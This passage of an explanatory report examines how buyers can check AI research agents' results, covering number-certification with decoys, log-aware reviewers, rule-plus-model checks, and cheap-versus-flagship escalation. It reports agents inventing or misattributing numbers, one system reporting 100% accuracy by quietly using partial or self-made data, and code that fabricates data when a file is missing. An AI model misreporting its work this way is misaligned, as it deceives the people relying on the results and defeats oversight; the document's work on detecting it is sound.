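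4. Compare with decoys. The program repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy.

In one paper, the agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match in its files was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The program did not certify it, and a human annotator also concluded that the number came from the wrong source.

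Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified (92%). But the program certifies only about 23% of the numbers it evaluates, and most of the others are also sound. Annotators traced an estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number, but it isn't evidence that the number is wrong.

Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the files is a much weaker test. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, most of which were real results in the wrong place.

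The context and decoy steps catch different errors. Requiring a matching context raised the share of accepted numbers that were sound from 77% to 92%, and the decoys did not raise it further. But when the researchers deliberately altered numbers to make them false, the decoys reduced the share of altered numbers that the program certified from 18.9% with the context score alone to 1.3%. An invented number is much like an altered one, so the decoys are the main protection against fabrication.

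Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the sound numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. The 19 that Opus accepted were all misattributed, and it rejected all six numbers that had no source in the files. This suggests a model reviewer may be better at spotting invented numbers than misattributed ones, although six is a very small sample. Of the 52 numbers that both Opus and the program accepted, 51 were sound.

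The program would not have helped the biologist with the missing file, because it skips whole numbers and would have ignored both the misattributed 140 and the fabricated 171. A certificate also doesn't show whether the experiment was any good.

Buyers can make numbers easier to trace by having a script copy them into the report from clearly labelled result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this would prevent most of the misattribution they found.

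### Giving the reviewer the logs

Reviewers need the logs to find results that the agent left out of the report, because tracing the reported numbers can't reveal them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help. They checked projects from two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the version that did best on the test data. For each flaw, they assembled 200 examples, half of which had the flaw, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which ones did.

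| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as random guessing. Adding the logs and code helped most in detecting leaked test data, raising correct verdicts from 45.5% to 80.0%. However, the researchers had planted those leaks and edited the logs to match, which may have made them easier to find than natural ones.

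The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If 10 papers in 100 were flawed, this reviewer would catch about 8 of them but also flag 27 of the 90 sound ones. Someone would have to examine every flag, and fewer than a quarter of them would be correct.

One of their experiments shows why the code matters. The researchers randomly flipped 20% of the labels in a test set, so an honest method should score no more than about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. Its code showed that the system had used only part of the data or made its own data, and the final papers sometimes didn't mention this.

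Later papers also find that reviewers miss a lot when they read only the text. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites FabScore's finding that AI reviewers overlooked 86% of fabricated claims. It also quotes accuracies of 55% and 82% for the study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, presumably from a revised version.

### Fixed rules, then a second model

VeriLoop combines automatic rules with a model reviewer. The rules run first and cost nothing per use. They look for reported decimals that don't appear in any log, numbers reported as positive that are negative in the log, results typed directly into the code, and code that generates fake data when a file is missing. A second model then reads the files and looks for errors that rules can't catch, such as a wrong formula.

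Yang, Shi and colleagues tested this on 16 finished projects, 7 of which had a defect. The rules blocked 5 of the 7, one of them for the wrong reason. They also blocked 2 of the 9 sound projects. In one of those, the report correctly described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, but the rules treated the missing minus sign as an error.

The model reviewers did better. OpenAI's Codex caught all seven defects in each of three attempts and raised no false alarms. Claude Haiku also caught all seven every time but raised two false alarms. Claude Sonnet, which costs more than Haiku, caught six and missed the same defect in every attempt, a script that divided by the wrong sample size. A cheap reviewer can therefore be good enough for some of this work, though a difference of one defect doesn't show that Haiku is better than Sonnet.

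These results probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers could see the 16 projects while they finished the rules, they had planted five of the seven defects, and they relabelled one project as sound after an internal audit. They then ran the finished rules on 21 new scenarios from SciIntegrity-Bench, which Claude Haiku attempted for a total of 32 cents. Haiku completed 18 of them, and the researchers found no misconduct in any. The rules wrongly flagged 2 of the 289 decimals they checked. Because there was no misconduct to find, the test couldn't measure how much the rules would catch. Finding no misconduct is encouraging for a small model, but with only 18 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 19%.

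A model from a different maker doesn't always review an agent's work better than one from the same maker. Yang, Shi and colleagues cite a study by Song (2026) in which neither arrangement was consistently better, but using both raised the share of errors caught from 43% to 57%.

They recommend letting the code rules block a report outright and passing the number warnings to the model reviewer as hints. That seems sensible because the code rules raised no false alarms on either set of projects.

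### Dividing the work between tiers

A buyer can use more than one model in a project and give the cheaper one the steps that a program can test. In the biologist's analysis, a script could have checked that step 4 had produced a table with a column for each of the second laboratory's samples, and that test would have failed at once because the file was missing. It is much harder to write a test for whether the agent chose the right statistical method or drew a reasonable conclusion, so a stronger model is more likely to be worth its price for those steps.

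*AgentRouter* (2026) reports that choosing a model for each step cut costs by 72% over 2,400 runs, with a quality loss of less than 3%. In its example, a document task with seven steps, the cost fell from 42 cents to 18 when a small model took on four of the steps, including extracting fields and putting them in a fixed format.

The saving is smaller when one central model does most of the work. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a team of agents that operates a phone. Using a cheap model for every role except the central one lowered the cost per task from $1.26 to $1.12. The success rate barely changed, although the experiment could not rule out a loss of up to six percentage points.

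Dividing the work between models can also hide invented results. In *Delegent* (2026), a flagship model leads the task and a small model handles the parts that need many tool calls. The flagship receives the small model's final report but none of the tool output, and its instructions limit it to a few targeted checks. This saves money because the flagship has less to read. But the tool output is also the evidence that would expose an invented value, so a system like this needs an automatic check on the small model's report.

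#### Escalation after a failed check

Another policy is to try the cheap model first and use a stronger one only if the result fails a check. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) estimated the savings from recorded runs on 466 software bugs. The small model was GLM-4.7-Flash, and the large one was GLM-4.7. On the full set of 500 bugs, the small model fixed 62% of the easy ones and the large model fixed 77%. On the hard ones, the small model fixed only 2% and the large model 36%.

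| | Large model only | Small model first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| Computing time (GPU-hours) | 2,585 | 2,160 |
| Average time per bug | 41.6 minutes | 84.5 minutes |

Trying the small model first used 16.4% less computing but took twice as long. Zhou and colleagues argue that a time limit on the small model is a good way to decide when to escalate. However, the largest saving came with a two-hour limit, which was already the maximum length of any run, so the limit had no effect. The decision to escalate depended instead on whether the small model's fix passed the benchmark's own tests, which a real user wouldn't have. The result therefore shows what escalation can save when checking is perfect and needs no extra resources.

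On the earlier figures for Luna and Astra, trying Luna first costs less per good result than using Astra alone only when checks are cheap. Suppose a buyer runs Luna, checks the result, and runs Astra if it fails. If the two models fail independently, this would complete 80% of the tasks, compared with 72% for Astra alone. At $1 per check, each good result would cost $12.18, against $16.02 with Astra alone. At $30 per check, it would cost $74.66, against $56.17. Under these assumptions, the cost per good result always falls between the costs for Luna alone and Astra alone, and the advantage over Luna alone is that more tasks get done.

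Assuming that the two models fail independently is optimistic, because a task that one model fails is often hard for the other. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) measured this effect on short mathematics questions. The predicted accuracy was 98.9%, assuming the stronger model would do as well as usual on the questions passed up to it, but the actual accuracy was just under 98%. Escalation made the whole set 2.19 times cheaper than always using the stronger model, or 2.70 times cheaper if the cost of the checks is left out.

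The trigger for escalation also matters. In *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), which uses biology questions, the stronger model takes over only when the cheap one declines to answer, fails, or gives an answer in the wrong format. This adds almost no cost, but a confident invented answer would never trigger it, so the policy is dangerous unless the cheap model stops when it can't answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) recommends comparing any trigger with escalating the same number of tasks at random, since sending more tasks to a stronger model will usually improve the results regardless of how they are chosen.

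The stronger model can start again or continue from where the cheap one stopped. Zhou and colleagues assumed a fresh start. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) keeps the cheap model's progress and sets the handover point during the run. It solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 137 when the handover came after a fixed number of actions, at similar cost. In a research task, continuing would also keep any invented data the cheap model had saved, so a fresh start seems safer after a failed integrity check.

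Predicting which tasks need the stronger model may not be worth the effort. Zhou and colleagues found that a perfect forecast of difficulty would have saved 17.9% of computing, only slightly more than trying the small model every time. In *Scrouting* (2026), a trained router for coding tasks sent 263 of 266 to the cheapest model, which is nearly the same as using that model for every task.

These studies cover coding, documents, phone apps, household simulations and short questions. The savings they report may not apply to a scientific analysis that takes hours and has no ready-made tests. Their success rates also don't measure how often an accepted result was invented.

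### How far to rely on tier

Using a flagship model for everything doesn't guarantee honest reports. None of the 15 papers by Claude Fable 5, an expensive model, passed the integrity audit in *Into the Unknown*. On the requests in K-Bench, Luna invented results as rarely as the far more expensive Sol. Better software can also make up for using a lower-tier model. On data preparation, a planning phase helped Claude Haiku 4.5 outscore Sonnet 4.6 in a basic setup. A buyer who uses a flagship without checking its work may end up with more false results than one who uses a cheap model and checks everything.

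The case for the flagship is strongest when checking is expensive. As the cost of a check rises, the price of the model matters less, and the cost of a good result depends mostly on the pass rate. A good result from Luna would approach 2.6 times the cost of one from Astra. This could apply when checking means repeating a laboratory experiment or taking a day of a specialist's time. If nobody can check the results, the buyer would keep 13 bad results out of 18 from Luna and 5 out of 18 from Astra. Even Astra's failure rate of 28% is too high for most scientific uses.

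In both cases the useful figure is the model's pass rate on similar work, which its tier predicts only loosely. A buyer with many tasks could measure it by running two or three models on past projects with known answers, and could remove a file from some of them to see which models stop. Even if thirty runs produced no invented results, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%, so a small trial is enough to rule out a bad model but not to show that a model is safe. The buyer should also repeat the trial periodically, because results can shift within about a day, as Claude Opus 5's did on Yang and Wang's flawed engineering problems.
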